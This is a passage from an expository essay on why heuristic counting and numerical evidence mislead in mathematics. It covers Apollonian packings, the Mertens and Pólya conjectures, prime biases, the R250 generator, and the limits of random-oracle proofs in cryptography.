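The crude count predicts 1.3 solutions up to that size. Elkies obtained infinitely many solutions from an elliptic curve lying inside the surface that the equation describes. The same kind of structure leaves Fermat's cubic without solutions, and the counting argument gives no way to tell the two cases apart.

### Passing every remainder test

For some cubic equations, remainders do seem to settle whether solutions exist. Browning and Wilsch (2025) discuss x³ + y³ + z³ = k, where negative numbers are allowed. Cubes leave remainder 0, 1 or 8 on division by 9, so three of them can never add up to a number that leaves 4 or 5. Heath-Brown conjectured that for every other k not divisible by a cube, the number of solutions up to B grows like a constant times ln B. Even here an identity can add solutions. For k = 1, Mahler found in 1936 that

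(9t⁴)³ + (3t − 9t⁴)³ + (1 − 9t³)³ = 1

for every t. This family alone outgrows any multiple of ln B, so a logarithmic count has to leave it out.

The heuristic fails more seriously for the equation 5x³ + 9y³ + 10z³ + 12w³ = 0, which Cassels and Guy studied in 1966. Its only solution in whole numbers is x = y = z = w = 0, although the heuristic predicts many more. There are about M⁴ choices of four numbers up to M, and the left side has size about M³, so the expected number of solutions grows in proportion to M. The equation also has solutions modulo every number, even excluding the useless ones in which all four variables share a factor.

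The explanation is a reciprocity law, a theorem that connects what happens at different primes. For each prime, a rule assigns a fraction (0, 1/3 or 2/3) to a candidate solution, using only its remainders on division by powers of that prime. The fractions for a solution must add up to a whole number. For this equation, they fail to do so for every combination of remainders that passes the separate tests, so the equation has no solution. Number theorists call this a Brauer–Manin obstruction.

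A random model corrected in the Hardy–Littlewood manner multiplies one factor for each prime, and so treats the results at different primes as independent. For the Cassels–Guy equation, all the factors and their product are positive, yet the equation has no nontrivial solutions because the results at different primes depend on each other. Studying any single prime more carefully could not reveal this dependence.

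### Apollonian circle packings

Draw three circles that touch one another inside a larger circle that touches all three. Then fill each gap with the circle that touches its three sides, and continue forever. The result is an Apollonian circle packing. The curvature of a circle is 1 divided by its radius, with a minus sign for the outer circle. Descartes found that four mutually touching circles with curvatures a, b, c and d satisfy

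(a + b + c + d)² = 2(a² + b² + c² + d²).

For given b, c and d, this equation has two solutions for a, which add up to 2(b + c + d). Replacing one circle with the other circle that touches the same three therefore changes its curvature from a to 2(b + c + d) − a, so a packing that starts with whole-number curvatures contains only whole numbers. The packing that starts with curvatures −3, 5, 8 and 8 continues with 12, 21 and 45.

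If the four starting numbers have no common factor, the remainders of the curvatures on division by 24 form one of six possible sets. In this packing they are 0, 5, 8, 12, 20 and 21. Elena Fuchs proved that there are no further restrictions of this kind for any modulus. The number of circles with curvature up to x grows like x^1.3057, which is faster than x, so a typical allowed number near x should occur many times, and more often as x grows. This suggested the local-global conjecture that every sufficiently large number with an allowed remainder occurs. Bourgain and Kontorovich proved in 2014 that the share of allowed numbers up to x that are missing tends to zero as x grows.

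Haag, Kertzer and colleagues (2023), in *The local-global conjecture for Apollonian circle packings is false*, disproved the conjecture for infinitely many packings. For example, the packing generated by the curvatures −3, 5, 8 and 8 contains no square curvatures. The squares of multiples of 6 (36, 144, 324 and so on) all have allowed remainders, so the conjecture implied that all but finitely many of them would occur.

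The proof uses the symbol (a/b). For an odd prime b that does not divide a, the symbol is +1 if a and some square leave the same remainder when divided by b, and −1 otherwise. For a composite b, it is the product of the symbols for b's prime factors, counting repeated factors, with a special convention for the prime 2. Quadratic reciprocity relates (a/b) to (b/a). Every curvature in this packing leaves remainder 0 or 1 when divided by 4, so the two symbols are equal whenever a and b are curvatures with no common factor. The argument has four steps.

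1. Take a circle of curvature n. For all circles that touch it and whose curvature c shares no factor with n, the symbol (c/n) is the same. This gives the circle a label, +1 or −1. The circle of curvature 5, for example, touches circles of curvature 8, 12 and 53. These leave remainders 3, 2 and 3 on division by 5, whereas squares leave only 0, 1 and 4, so its label is −1.
2. If two touching circles have curvatures a and b with no common factor, their labels are (b/a) and (a/b), which are equal by reciprocity.
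3. A chain of touching circles connects any two circles in the packing, and one can choose the chain so that neighbours never share a factor. Every circle therefore has the same label, −1.
4. A circle whose curvature was a square would have label +1, because each prime factor would enter the product an even number of times. So there is no such circle.

For other packings, Haag and colleagues use similar labels to rule out families such as 2n², 3n² and 6n². For two of the six remainder types, they also define a finer label with values 1, i, −1 and −i. A reciprocity law for fourth powers implies that this label is constant throughout each packing. The packing that starts from −8, 12, 25 and 25 contains the square 25 but no fourth power.

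The restriction comes from the way a packing grows. Descartes's equation alone does not impose it, because a larger set of moves that preserves the equation leads to all the other packings too, and together the packings contain every whole number.

### What the circle data had shown

The best earlier evidence for the conjecture came from *Some experiments with integral Apollonian circle packings* (2010), in which Fuchs and Sanden computed the curvatures of two packings up to 500 million. In the packing generated by circles of curvature −1, 2, 2 and 3, every allowed number above a million occurred, typically hundreds of times. But this packing belongs to one of only two types for which nobody has found a reciprocity obstruction. Kontorovich said in Quanta Magazine's *Two Students Unravel a Widely Believed Math Conjecture* (2023) that mathematicians trusted the conjecture mostly because the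 two or three best-studied packings fitted it so well.

In the other packing, from −11, 21, 24 and 28, every number above 100 million with remainder 13 or 21 occurred, but some with remainders 0, 4, 12 and 16 were missing. Fuchs and Sanden attributed these gaps to lower averages. They calculated that between 400 and 500 million, a number with remainder 0 or 12 should occur 24 times on average, compared with 73 times for remainder 13. If the counts followed a Poisson distribution, an average of 24 would make the chance that a given number is missing about 3 in 100 billion. But they had no prediction for how widely the counts should scatter, so they had no reason to find the gaps suspicious.

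The later theorem rules out every number of the form n² or 3n² in this packing. That excludes about 1,860 of the nearly 17 million numbers between 400 and 500 million that have one of those four remainders. Haag and colleagues' computations show that these are the only ones missing in that range, though they had looked like the last few gaps left by chance.

| Starting curvatures | Families ruled out by reciprocity | Other missing numbers up to 10¹⁰ | Largest of these |
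|---|---|---|---|
| −1, 2, 2, 3 | none known | 61 | 97,287 |
| −3, 5, 8, 8 | n², 6n² | 676 | 3,122,880 |
| −11, 21, 24, 28 | n², 3n² | 21,003 | 176,441,136 |
| −8, 12, 25, 25 | n⁴, 4n⁴, 9n⁴, 36n⁴ | 47,070 | 517,280,220 |

Haag and colleagues now conjecture that every packing is missing only finitely many numbers outside these families. Their computations fit the conjecture, since in each of 42 packings the largest such number they found was less than a tenth of their search limit.

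They came across the law while studying something else. Summer Haag was plotting which pairs of curvatures occur together in some packing, with black dots for pairs that never do. Plots up to 1,000 looked as expected, but one of the plots up to 10,000 had regular rows and columns of black dots. James Rickards, who had written the underlying program, first suspected a bug. The dots showed that a number of the form 24m² never shares a packing with one of the form 8n² unless 3 divides n. In the packings where both have allowed remainders, one label rules out 8n² and the other rules out 24m². The missing numbers become rarer among larger numbers in any single packing, but they lined up in a plot that pooled many packings.

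*The Local-Global Conjecture is False for Generalized Circle Packings* (2025) finds the same kind of obstruction among packings built on octahedral, cubic, square and triangular patterns. In all these examples, and in the Apollonian ones, every prime factor of the constant in front of n² also restricts the remainders, which could have been a clue to where such laws occur. *Eisenstein circle packings and the Eisenpint Schmidt arrangement* (2026) breaks that pattern by proving that certain packings miss all numbers of the form 6n² and 3(2n + 1)², although division by 3 imposes no restriction on them.

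The conjecture does hold for Soddy sphere packings, the three-dimensional relative, as Kontorovich proved in 2019. Zaremba's conjecture is that every whole number is the denominator of a fraction whose continued fraction uses only the numbers 1 to 5. Remainders don't rule out any denominators, and Bourgain and Kontorovich have proved the conjecture for almost all of them, which is as much as they had proved for circles. Quanta Magazine reports that the circle result has weakened confidence in Zaremba's conjecture.

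### Polynomials over finite fields

Number theorists often test conjectures about whole numbers on polynomials with coefficients in a finite field, where proofs are easier. The simplest such field, F₂, has only the elements 0 and 1, with 1 + 1 = 0. Polynomials in a variable u take the place of whole numbers, and irreducible polynomials, which do not factor, take the place of primes. About one in n polynomials of degree n is irreducible, as about one in ln N whole numbers near N is prime.

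Substituting a polynomial g(u) for T in T⁸ + u³ gives the value g⁸ + u³. If g has degree 20, the value has degree 160, so about 1/160 of the million or so values should be irreducible, or about 6,500, before the usual correction for divisibility by small irreducible polynomials. The correction cannot reduce this to zero, because g = 0 gives u³ and g = 1 gives u³ + 1, which have no common factor. But Conrad, Conrad and Gross, in *Prime Specialization in Genus 0*, recall Richard Swan's result that g⁸ + u³ is never irreducible, whatever the degree of g.

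What decides the matter is the Möbius function μ. It is 0 for a polynomial with a repeated factor, and otherwise +1 or −1 according to whether the number of irreducible factors is even or odd. An irreducible polynomial has one factor, so its μ is −1. If g(0) = 0, then u divides g and u³ divides g⁸ + u³, so μ is 0. If g(0) = 1, the number of factors is always even. For g = 1 the value is (u + 1)(u² + u + 1), and for g = u + 1 it is

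u⁸ + u³ + 1 = (u³ + u + 1)(u⁵ + u³ + u² + u + 1).

For whole numbers, nobody knows a way to find μ in general without factoring. For polynomials over a finite field there is a formula, which is simplest when the field has an odd number of elements. In that case it uses the discriminant, a quantity computed from the coefficients that is zero exactly when the polynomial has a repeated root. If the discriminant is zero, so is μ. Otherwise, μ is determined by the degree and whether the discriminant is a square in the field.

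The formula becomes very simple when T appears only in powers divisible by p, where p is the characteristic of the field (the number of times one must add 1 to itself to get 0). The discriminant depends on a derivative, and the derivative of g^p, p·g^(p−1)·g′, is zero because p is zero in the field, so g′ drops out. Conrad and colleagues prove that μ is then essentially periodic. Once the degree of g is large enough, μ depends only on the remainder of g on division by one fixed polynomial, the degree of g modulo 4, and whether the leading coefficient is a square. In characteristic 2 the calculation is harder, and the theorem requires powers of T divisible by 4.

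One example is T¹² + (u + 1)T⁶ + u⁴ over F₃, which has the elements 0, 1 and 2. If g has degree at least 2 and g(0) is not 0, μ is +1 when g(1) = 0 and −1 when g(1) is 1 or 2. So two thirds of the values without repeated factors have an odd number of factors, instead of the half expected by chance. If irreducible values are more common in the same proportion, there should be 4/3 as many as predicted. The tables in Keith Conrad's *Irreducible Values of Polynomials* agree with this and include larger discrepancies.

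| Expression and field | Degree of g | Predicted irreducible values | Actual number |
|---|---|---|---|
| T¹² + (u + 1)T⁶ + u⁴ over F₃ | 16 | 1,437,268 | 1,914,254 |
| T⁴ + u over F₂ | 15 | 546 | 1,076 |
| T⁴ + u over F₂ | 16 | 1,024 | 0 |
| T³ + u over F₃ | 14 | 227,760 | 455,256 |
| T³ + u over F₃ | 16 | 1,793,613 | 0 |
| T¹⁰ + u over F₅ | 16 | 7,629,394,531 | 0 |

The three mathematicians noticed the law from tables like these. Their first explanation, that μ must take one sign more often than the other, failed for another expression over F₃, T⁹ + (2u² + u)T⁶ + (2u + 2)T³ + u² + 2u + 1. Its values have μ equal to +1 and −1 equally often in every degree, yet none of them is irreducible when the degree of g is 5, 9 or 13. In those degrees, μ is −1 only for values divisible by u − 1 or u − 2, which are therefore reducible. The imbalance appears only when those values are excluded, so the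 overall average does not show it.

The corrected conjecture multiplies the old prediction by 1 minus the average of μ over the remaining values, again ignoring those with repeated factors. It is unproved, but Conrad and colleagues report an excellent fit with all their data. Conrad and Conrad add in *The Möbius function and the residue theorem* that this one obstruction explains every known counterexample. The obstruction has no known counterpart for whole numbers, where the Hardy–Littlewood prediction stands. Swan published his example in 1962 while studying how polynomials factor, but as far as Conrad can tell, nobody noticed for some forty years that it contradicted the prediction for polynomials.

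## Numerical checks that agree for a long time and then fail

A small table exposed the wrong prediction for polynomials, because it showed no irreducible values where the prediction gave thousands. Other false statements agree with every value computed so far. How much support such agreement gives depends on what the alternatives predict for the same range. If we would expect the same values up to 10¹⁶ whether a conjecture is true or false, computing them doesn't help us decide which it is.

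### Pólya's conjecture

In 1919 George Pólya noticed that, among the numbers up to x, those with an even number of prime factors never seemed to outnumber those with an odd number. Repeated factors are counted separately, so 10 has two and 12 has three. If L(x) is the size of the first group minus the size of the second, Pólya's conjecture is that L(x) ≤ 0 for every x from 2 onwards.

Pólya's conjecture says that, for every n ≥ 2, at least half of the integers from 1 to n have an odd number of prime factors, counted with multiplicity. Brian Haselgrove disproved it in 1958 without finding a counterexample. Sherman Lehman found one two years later, and in 1980 Minoru Tanaka showed that the smallest is n = 906,150,257. Slightly beyond that point, the integers with an even number of prime factors outnumber the others by 829 out of more than 906 million, but they soon fall back into the minority.

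The obvious random model flips a fair coin for each number to decide whether its number of prime factors is even or odd. Under this model L changes sign infinitely often, so the model correctly predicts that Pólya's conjecture is false. But a fair coin has only about a 1 in 38,000 chance of producing 906 million flips in which heads never lead, so the data should have been very surprising to anyone who trusted the model.

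The heuristic leaves out a drift. L(x) fluctuates around −0.685√x rather than around 0, and near 906 million that is about −20,600. The sum could therefore become positive only once an upward fluctuation reached about 0.7√x. The long run of agreement reflected a real tendency for numbers with an odd number of prime factors to be in the majority, but they are not always.

### Primes against the logarithmic integral

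The logarithmic integral li(x), which is the integral of 1/ln t up to x, estimates π(x), the number of primes up to x. It has been slightly too large wherever anyone has checked. Up to a million, there are 78,498 primes and li(x) is too large by 130. Jan Büthe proved that π(x) stays below li(x) for x from 2 to 10¹⁹. But Littlewood proved in 1914 that li(x) − π(x) changes sign infinitely often. Stanley Skewes gave the first upper bounds for the first crossing, starting with 10^(10^(10^34)) if the Riemann hypothesis is true. Later computations, including those of Kuok Fai Chao and Roger Plymen, established a crossing near 1.4 × 10³¹⁶. Number theorists expect this to be the first, but nobody has excluded an earlier one.

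The zeros of the Riemann zeta function explain both the bias and the crossing. This function is the sum of 1/nˢ over all whole numbers n, extended to complex values of s. The Riemann hypothesis says that all its zeros, apart from some simple ones at negative even numbers, have real part 1/2. They come in pairs 1/2 ± iγ, and the smallest γ is about 14.13. If the hypothesis is true, then for large x

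(π(x) − li(x)) / (√x / ln x) ≈ −1 − 2 · (the sum of sin(γ ln x)/γ over all γ > 0).

The −1 arises because li(x) estimates a count in which each square of a prime counts as one half, and there are about 2√x/ln x such squares up to x. Each zero adds a wave in ln x with height 2/γ, and π(x) overtakes li(x) when the waves together exceed 1. The first wave has a height of 0.14. Even if the first 20 waves all peaked at once, they would add up to only 0.98.

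Crossings are therefore rare. Michael Rubinstein and Peter Sarnak calculated in 1994 that π(x) exceeds li(x) for about 0.00000026 of all x, measured on a logarithmic scale. They assumed the Riemann hypothesis and the linear independence conjecture, which says that no combination of the γ's with whole-number coefficients adds up to 0 unless all the coefficients are 0. Under the second assumption, the waves drift in and out of step as if they were unrelated.

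The observed bias does persist on average. Despite the crossings, the integral of π(t) − li(t) from 2 to x is negative for every x > 2. *The centre of mass of the primes* (2026) cites Johnston's proof that this is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge has proved.

### Why the waves take so long to line up

Suppose N unrelated waves must all be within a tenth of a cycle of their peaks at the same time. This happens at a random moment with probability about (1/5)ᴺ, so we should expect to wait until ln x is around 5ᴺ. Crossings come sooner because many waves can line up partially, but the waiting time still grows exponentially with the number of waves needed.

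There are roughly T ln T zeros with γ up to T, so for their waves to line up, ln x has to be exponential in about T. By the time we reach x, we can therefore expect to have seen the waves up to about T = ln ln x line up. Their total height grows only like a power of ln T, which is a power of ln ln ln x. Ng (2018), in *The distribution of the summatory function of the Möbius function*, quotes an unpublished argument by Hugh Montgomery that the power is 2 for the primes when they are counted with logarithmic weights.

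The triple logarithm is 1.28 at x = 10¹⁶ and 1.89 at x = 10³¹⁶. Adding three hundred digits to x increases the triple logarithm by less than 50%, and extending a computer check to ten or a hundred times as many numbers hardly changes it.

### The Mertens conjecture

The Möbius function μ is defined for whole numbers as it is for polynomials, with primes in place of irreducible polynomials, so each μ(n) is 0, +1 or −1. The Mertens function M(x) is the sum of μ(n) for n up to x. In 1897, Franz Mertens computed M by hand up to 10,000 and conjectured from his table that |M(x)| < √x for every x > 1 (Hurst, 2026, *Practical Computations of the Mertens Function*). The conjecture attracted attention because it implies the Riemann hypothesis.

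Robert von Sterneck extended the table and proposed the stronger bound ½√x for all x above 200. In 1963 Gerhard Neubauer found a counterexample near 7.76 × 10⁹. The original bound looks much safer. Beyond the first few dozen numbers, |M(x)| stays at or below 0.571√x up to 10¹⁶, the limit of the complete computation in Hurst (2016), *Computations of the Mertens Function and Improved Bounds on the Mertens Conjecture*. In 2026 Hurst computed two isolated values, M(10²⁴) = 7,189,337,839 and M(10²⁵) = −258,560,632,948, which are about 0.007√x and −0.08√x.

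The conjecture is nevertheless false. Odlyzko and te Riele, in *Disproof of the Mertens Conjecture* (1985), showed that M(x)/√x exceeds 1.06 for arbitrarily large x and also falls below −1.009. They wrote M(x)/√x as a sum of waves, one for each pair of zeros, and looked for a value of ln x at which the most important waves would peak together. This meant finding a point of a many-dimensional grid close to a given target, and an algorithm for such problems had appeared only three years earlier. The method disproves the conjecture without computing M at any counterexample. Hurst used it in 2016 to improve the two figures to 1.826054 and −1.837625.

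Nobody knows where the Mertens conjecture first fails. A theorem of János Pintz, applied to the original data, puts the first failure below exp(3.21 × 10⁶⁴). Kim and Nguyen (2025), in *On counterexamples to the Mertens conjecture*, lowered this bound to exp(1.96 × 10¹⁹), a number with about 8.5 billion billion digits. They lined up 140 waves using newer lattice algorithms, developed largely for cryptography. Their search produced 17,406 candidates, one of which gave a smoothed version of M(x)/√x equal to −1.007, just below the −1 needed for a counterexample.

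Kim and Nguyen's result also undercut a second extrapolation from data, by Tadej Kotnik and Jan van de Lune, who had fitted the peaks of |M(x)|/√x with the curve ½√(ln ln ln x). This curve reaches 1 near exp(5.15 × 10²³), so they expected the first counterexample there. Kim and Nguyen's exponent is 26,000 times smaller. A curve fitted to the known peaks can't reliably predict the first counterexample, because the triple logarithm barely changes over the range where the peaks are known.

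### What coin flips predict for M(x)

Suppose a fair coin decides between +1 and −1 for every number that no square divides. These make up 6/π², or about 61%, of all numbers. The random sum up to x then has a standard deviation of 0.78√x. By the law of the iterated logarithm, with probability 1 it comes arbitrarily close, again and again, to

√(2 · 0.61 · x ln ln x).

This eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of √x, so the model predicts that Mertens's conjecture is false. That prediction was correct, although extrapolation from the table had suggested that the conjecture was true.

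But the model does much worse on the size of the fluctuations. At any given large x, it gives a 20% chance that the sum exceeds √x in absolute value. Under the model, the chance that the sum stays within 0.571√x for every x from a few dozen to 10¹⁶ is far below one in a billion. The table is therefore very strong evidence against coin flips as a description of M, but almost no evidence that |M(x)| stays below √x forever.

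The coin-flip model leaves out how the values of μ are related across all scales, which happens because a number's prime factors determine the sign of μ. These relationships make the sum M(x) + M(x/2) + M(x/3) + ⋯ exactly 1 for every x. If coin flips replaced μ, the sum would typically be about as large as x.

*Analytic Number Theory and Algebraic Asymptotic Analysis* (2024) sets out two rival conjectures about the true size. Good and Churchhouse, and independently Lévy, proposed peaks of order √(x ln ln x), as for coin flips. Steven Gonek proposed

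√x · (ln ln ln x)^(5/4),

and Ng's wave calculation supports him. The calculation assumes the Riemann hypothesis, linear independence and a conjecture about how small the derivative of the zeta function gets at its zeros. That derivative matters because the wave for a zero ρ has height 2/|ρζ′(ρ)|. Lamzouri (2023), in *An effective Linear Independence conjecture*, derives half of Gonek's conjecture, that peaks of at least this order occur infinitely often, from a sharper independence assumption and the same conjecture about the derivative.

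Gonek's formula is probably better, since it uses what we know about the zeros. The two formulas differ greatly in the range where Mertens's conjecture is known to fail. At x = exp(1.96 × 10¹⁹), a coin-flip model would allow peaks of about 7√x, but Kim and Nguyen had to search for a value that just passed √x.

### What the proof of the Riemann hypothesis settles

Alpöge released his proof on 20 November 2026. He had found it with Anthropic's model Claude and written it for Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof and confirmed that its theorem is exactly the Riemann hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. Several independently written checkers accepted the proof. The original has 17 million lines. Rubinstein reports that Luke Sernau and colleagues had rewritten it in about 76,000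 lines by 25 November, and that the shorter version passed all his checks too.

For Möbius sums, the proof settles the exponent. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the statement that, for every ε > 0, |M(x)| is at most a constant times x^(1/2+ε). The coin-flip model was right about this. It also makes unconditional a sharper bound by Soundararajan, which Pintz (2026), in *Oscillation of partial sums of the Möbius function*, describes as the best available under the hypothesis:

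√x · exp((ln x)^(1/2) · (ln ln x)¹⁴).

This bound is still far larger than either conjectured size. As written, it improves on the trivial bound |M(x)| ≤ x only when x has more than 10⁶⁰ digits.

The proof does not show how large M(x)/√x becomes. Pintz notes that we do not even know whether |M(x)| ≤ 2√x for all x. Albert Ingham proved in 1942 that M(x)/√x is unbounded in both directions, but he assumed the Riemann hypothesis and linear independence, both unproved. Pintz writes that proving even the upward half unconditionally seems hopeless.

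It also remains open whether all the zeros are simple, meaning that none is a repeated root. Xu (2026), in *Simple zeros of the Riemann zeta-function*, shows that at least 71.27% are, given the Riemann hypothesis. But a single double zero would make M(x) as large as a constant times √x · ln x infinitely often, and both Gonek's conjecture and the coin-flip estimate would then be wrong.

### The last digits of consecutive primes

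Apart from 2 and 5, every prime ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9. Among the first 100 million primes, the count for each of these digits is within 600 of 25 million. If the last digits of consecutive primes were independent, each of the 16 possible pairs would occur about 6.25 million times, give or take a few thousand. Robert Lemke Oliver and Kannan Soundararajan (2016), in *Unexpected biases in the distribution of consecutive primes*, reported these counts instead.

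| Prime ends in | Next ends in 1 | Next ends in 3 | Next ends in 7 | Next ends in 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,623,042 | 7,429,438 | 7,504,612 | 5,442,345 |
| 3 | 6,010,982 | 4,442,562 | 7,043,695 | 7,502,896 |
| 7 | 6,373,981 | 6,755,195 | 4,439,355 | 7,431,870 |
| 9 | 7,991,431 | 6,372,941 | 6,012,739 | 4,622,916 |

Consecutive primes have the same last digit 18% of the time instead of 25%. This is partly because, after a prime ending in 1, numbers ending in 3, 7 and 9 come before the next number ending in 1, and any of them could be prime. Near two billion, where this list ends, a number ending in 1, 3, 7 or 9 has about a 12% chance of being prime. If these chances were independent, the last digit would repeat about 20.6% of the time, so this effect accounts for more than half of the bias.

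Lemke Oliver and Soundararajan derived the rest from the Hardy–Littlewood conjecture about patterns of primes. Its correction factors average out to 1 over all differences, but over short ranges the average is slightly less than 1, and the shortfall falls on differences that are multiples of 10. The shortfall grows with the logarithm of the gap, which is typically about ln x. They therefore conjecture a bias whose leading term is proportional to

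ln ln x / ln x.

For a repeated last digit, the leading term lowers the count by 1.5 times this amount. The bias goes to zero, and all 16 pairs should become equally common in the limit, but the leading term only drops below 1% for numbers with about 450 digits. Anyone extrapolating from the table would conclude, probably wrongly, that primes permanently avoid repeating a last digit.

### Two conjectures that cannot both be true

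In 1923 Hardy and Littlewood proposed two conjectures that both had good support. One is their formula for prime patterns, which implies that any pattern without a local obstruction occurs infinitely often. The other says that no stretch of y consecutive numbers starting after x, with x and y at least 2, contains more primes than the first y numbers do. In symbols,

π(x + y) ≤ π(x) + π(y).

This is very plausible, because primes become rarer as numbers grow and nobody has found a counterexample. Douglas Hensley and Ian Richards showed in 1973 that at least one of the two conjectures must be false.

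Their idea is to count the negatives of primes as well. There are 1,229 primes up to 10,000, but the interval from −5,000 to 5,000 contains 2 × 669 = 1,338 primes and negatives of primes, because primes are denser near zero. This arrangement cannot recur among large primes, because the small primes in it cause local obstructions. Removing the obstructions requires dropping some members, but Hensley and Richards proved that for long enough intervals, of length y, more than π(y) members can be kept. If the pattern conjecture is true, such an arrangement recurs infinitely often among the primes, and each recurrence violates the second conjecture.

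Thomas Engelsma later found an explicit arrangement of 447 numbers in an interval of length 3,159, but there are only 446 primes up to 3,159. For a copy of the arrangement to appear among the primes, 447 numbers must all be prime, and each has a chance of only about 1/ln x. The pattern formula puts the first copy somewhere between 10¹⁷⁴ and 10¹¹⁹⁹. No search could get that far, so the lack of a known counterexample is weak evidence for the second conjecture. Most number theorists believe the pattern conjecture, which makes exact predictions that have held up, and expect the second conjecture to be false.

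### A random-number generator that passed its tests

Computer simulations usually take their random numbers from a fixed formula. Programmers test the output for properties such as even frequencies and independence between neighbouring numbers, then treat it as random. Alan Ferrenberg, David Landau and Joanna Wong (1992), in *Monte Carlo Simulations*, checked several random number generators on a problem with a known answer.

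They simulated the two-dimensional Ising model, a simple model of a magnet in which each site of a grid has a spin pointing up or down, and neighbouring spins have lower energy when they agree. The grid had 16 × 16 sites and was at the critical temperature, where large regions of agreeing spins form and break up. Its exact average energy is −1.4531 per spin in the usual units. For each generator they made ten runs of ten million steps using the Wolff algorithm, which picks a spin at random, grows a cluster from it by adding agreeing neighbours with a fixed probability, and then flips the entire cluster.

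A respected generator called R250 gave an energy about 0.13% too low. This was roughly 40 times the statistical error, so longer runs would only have made the wrong answer look more certain. An older generator that experts considered cruder gave the right energy. R250 produced no comparable error with the Metropolis algorithm, which updates one spin at a time.

R250 makes each new number by comparing the numbers 103 and 250 places earlier bit by bit, writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree. Any two of the three numbers look independent, so tests that compare pairs find nothing wrong, but any two determine the third exactly. Growing one Wolff cluster on this grid can take a few hundred random numbers, enough for all three to affect the same cluster. The Metropolis algorithm spreads the three numbers over separate decisions about individual spins, where their dependence has much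 less effect on the energy.

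## Random oracles and the fixed functions that replace them

R250 gave wrong answers because the Wolff algorithm happened to bring its three related numbers together. In cryptography, people search for such relations. An attacker has the complete program of the function that replaces a random one and can use it in any way, yet the usual argument that a system is safe treats that function as random.

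### What a proof with a random oracle shows

A random oracle is an idealised hash function. Its outputs are chosen at random, independently of one another, and then stay fixed. Everyone can query it, including attackers. In *Random Oracles are Practical*, Bellare and Rogaway (1993) turned scattered earlier uses of this idea into a general method. The designer defines security in a setting with a random oracle, designs a protocol and proves it secure in that setting, and then replaces the oracle with a real hash function.

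One of their encryption schemes shows how heavily such a proof relies on the oracle. The scheme uses a function f that anyone can compute but only the owner of a secret key can reverse. The sender picks a random string r and scrambles the message by combining it with the oracle's answer to r, using the same bit-by-bit comparison as R250. The sender then transmits the scrambled message along with f(r). The owner of the key recovers r from f(r), queries the oracle and unscrambles the message.

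Suppose an attacker can tell the encryptions of two messages apart. Until the attacker queries the oracle about r, every answer is equally likely, so the scrambled text gives no information about the message. A successful attacker must therefore query r reasonably often. Because f(r) is public, anyone watching the queries could recognise r and so reverse f without the key. The scheme is therefore secure if f is hard to reverse. It is also faster than an older scheme with a comparable proof, because it applies f once per message rather than once per bit.

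This proof assumes that the oracle's answers are independent of everything else and that the only way to learn anything about an answer is to ask for it. A real hash function has neither property. Attackers run the program themselves, so there are no queries to watch, and they can study its code as well as its outputs. Bellare and Rogaway acknowledged this, calling the replacement of the oracle "only a heuristic whose success we trust from experience".

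They accepted the heuristic because a random function has all the properties people expect of a hash function, while no definition they knew of captured most of them. Their example was MD5, a hash function with 128-bit outputs, applied to short inputs. They expected that nobody could find an input that the function maps to itself, or one whose output contains more than 120 ones. For a random function, the chance that a given output has more than 120 ones is about 3 in 10²⁸.

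A proof of this kind rules out every attack that only queries the function and doesn't depend on how it works. Many cryptographers concluded that any other attack would have to exploit a flaw in the particular hash function, and that the scheme itself was sound.

### A scheme that fails with every real function

In *The Random Oracle Methodology, Revisited* (1998), Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi disproved this conclusion by constructing a signature scheme and an encryption scheme that are secure with a random oracle but insecure with any real function in its place.

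It is easy to prove a weaker result, that for any one hash function h, some system is secure with a random oracle but insecure with h. In one such system, a user reveals a secret whenever the oracle's answer to a message equals h's output for that message. With 256-bit answers, a random oracle agrees with h on a given message with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶. If h replaces the oracle, the two always agree and the user always reveals the secret. Bellare and Rogaway had anticipated such tricks and required the protocol to be "independent" of the hash function, though they did not define the word.

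Canetti and colleagues therefore considered a harder case, in which the designer must fix the scheme first. Someone then chooses a family of functions and draws one member at random, using a public string called a seed. The scheme cannot mention the function because it is chosen later. The argument for signatures still works, as follows.

1. Every real hash function has a short program. Its users need the program and the seed to compute the function, so an attacker has them too, and they are short enough to send as a message.
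2. Any message can serve as a program, and a computer can run that program on any input, including the message itself.
3. With a random oracle, the answer to a message m has nothing to do with what the program m outputs when it runs on m. With 256-bit answers the two agree with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶, so even 2⁸⁰ attempts have less than a 2⁻¹⁷⁶ chance of finding a match.
4. If a real function replaces the oracle and m is the program of that function, the two agree with certainty, because they are the same calculation.
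5. Take a secure signature scheme and add one rule: if the two agree for a message, the signer outputs the secret key instead of a signature. With a random oracle the rule practically never takes effect, so the scheme remains secure. With a real function, anyone who requests a signature on the function's own program receives the key.

The signer must work within a fixed time limit, but no single limit is long enough for every efficient hash function. Canetti and colleagues solve this problem by making the requester supply a short proof that the two outputs agree. Silvio Micali had devised this kind of proof, and checking one takes far less time than running the program. The result for signatures needs no unproved assumption, while the result for encryption assumes only that some scheme is secure with a random oracle.

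A random function, by contrast, almost certainly has no short program. A complete table of 256-bit answers to all 256-bit inputs takes 2²⁶⁴ bits, so there are 2^(2²⁶⁴) such functions, but fewer than 2^1,000,001 programs of up to a million bits. The digits of π also differ from a random sequence in having a short program. That difference seemed harmless for π because few questions about digits depend on the length of the shortest program. Canetti and colleagues constructed a question about functions that depends only on that length.

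### Why a better hash function does not help

Switching to another hash function can avoid a weakness found in a particular one, but it does not defeat the argument above, because the attacker can submit the new function's program instead. Drawing the function at random from a huge family does not help either, since the attacker also has the seed. The flaw is in the random model, which omits the fact that the function has a program.

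Canetti and colleagues point out that the same modification works for practically any cryptographic application. So almost every scheme with a random oracle proof has a nearly identical version with an equally good proof but no secure implementation.

The argument requires the function to accept its own description as an input, so allowing only inputs shorter than the description partly avoids the argument. Canetti and colleagues showed that this restriction is not enough to preserve all the oracle's useful properties if the description is shorter than the input and output combined. They left open whether functions with longer descriptions could succeed. They later extended the insecure signature schemes to ones that sign only short messages.

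Real functions also differ from random oracles in being fixed before the attack begins. A function with 256-bit outputs has more possible inputs than outputs, so at least two inputs share an output. A very simple program that prints such a pair therefore exists, even if nobody knows it. With a random oracle, no program written in advance can contain such a pair except by luck, and finding one takes around 2¹²⁸ queries. In *How to Simulate Random Oracles with Auxiliary Input*, Dodis, Jain and colleagues (2026) call the random oracle model "overly optimistic" when attackers have such advance information, because it often implies a level of security that no real hash function can reach. In 2007, Dominique Unruh proposed a correction that gives the attacker a limited amount of information about the oracle beforehand.

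### The random oracle hypothesis

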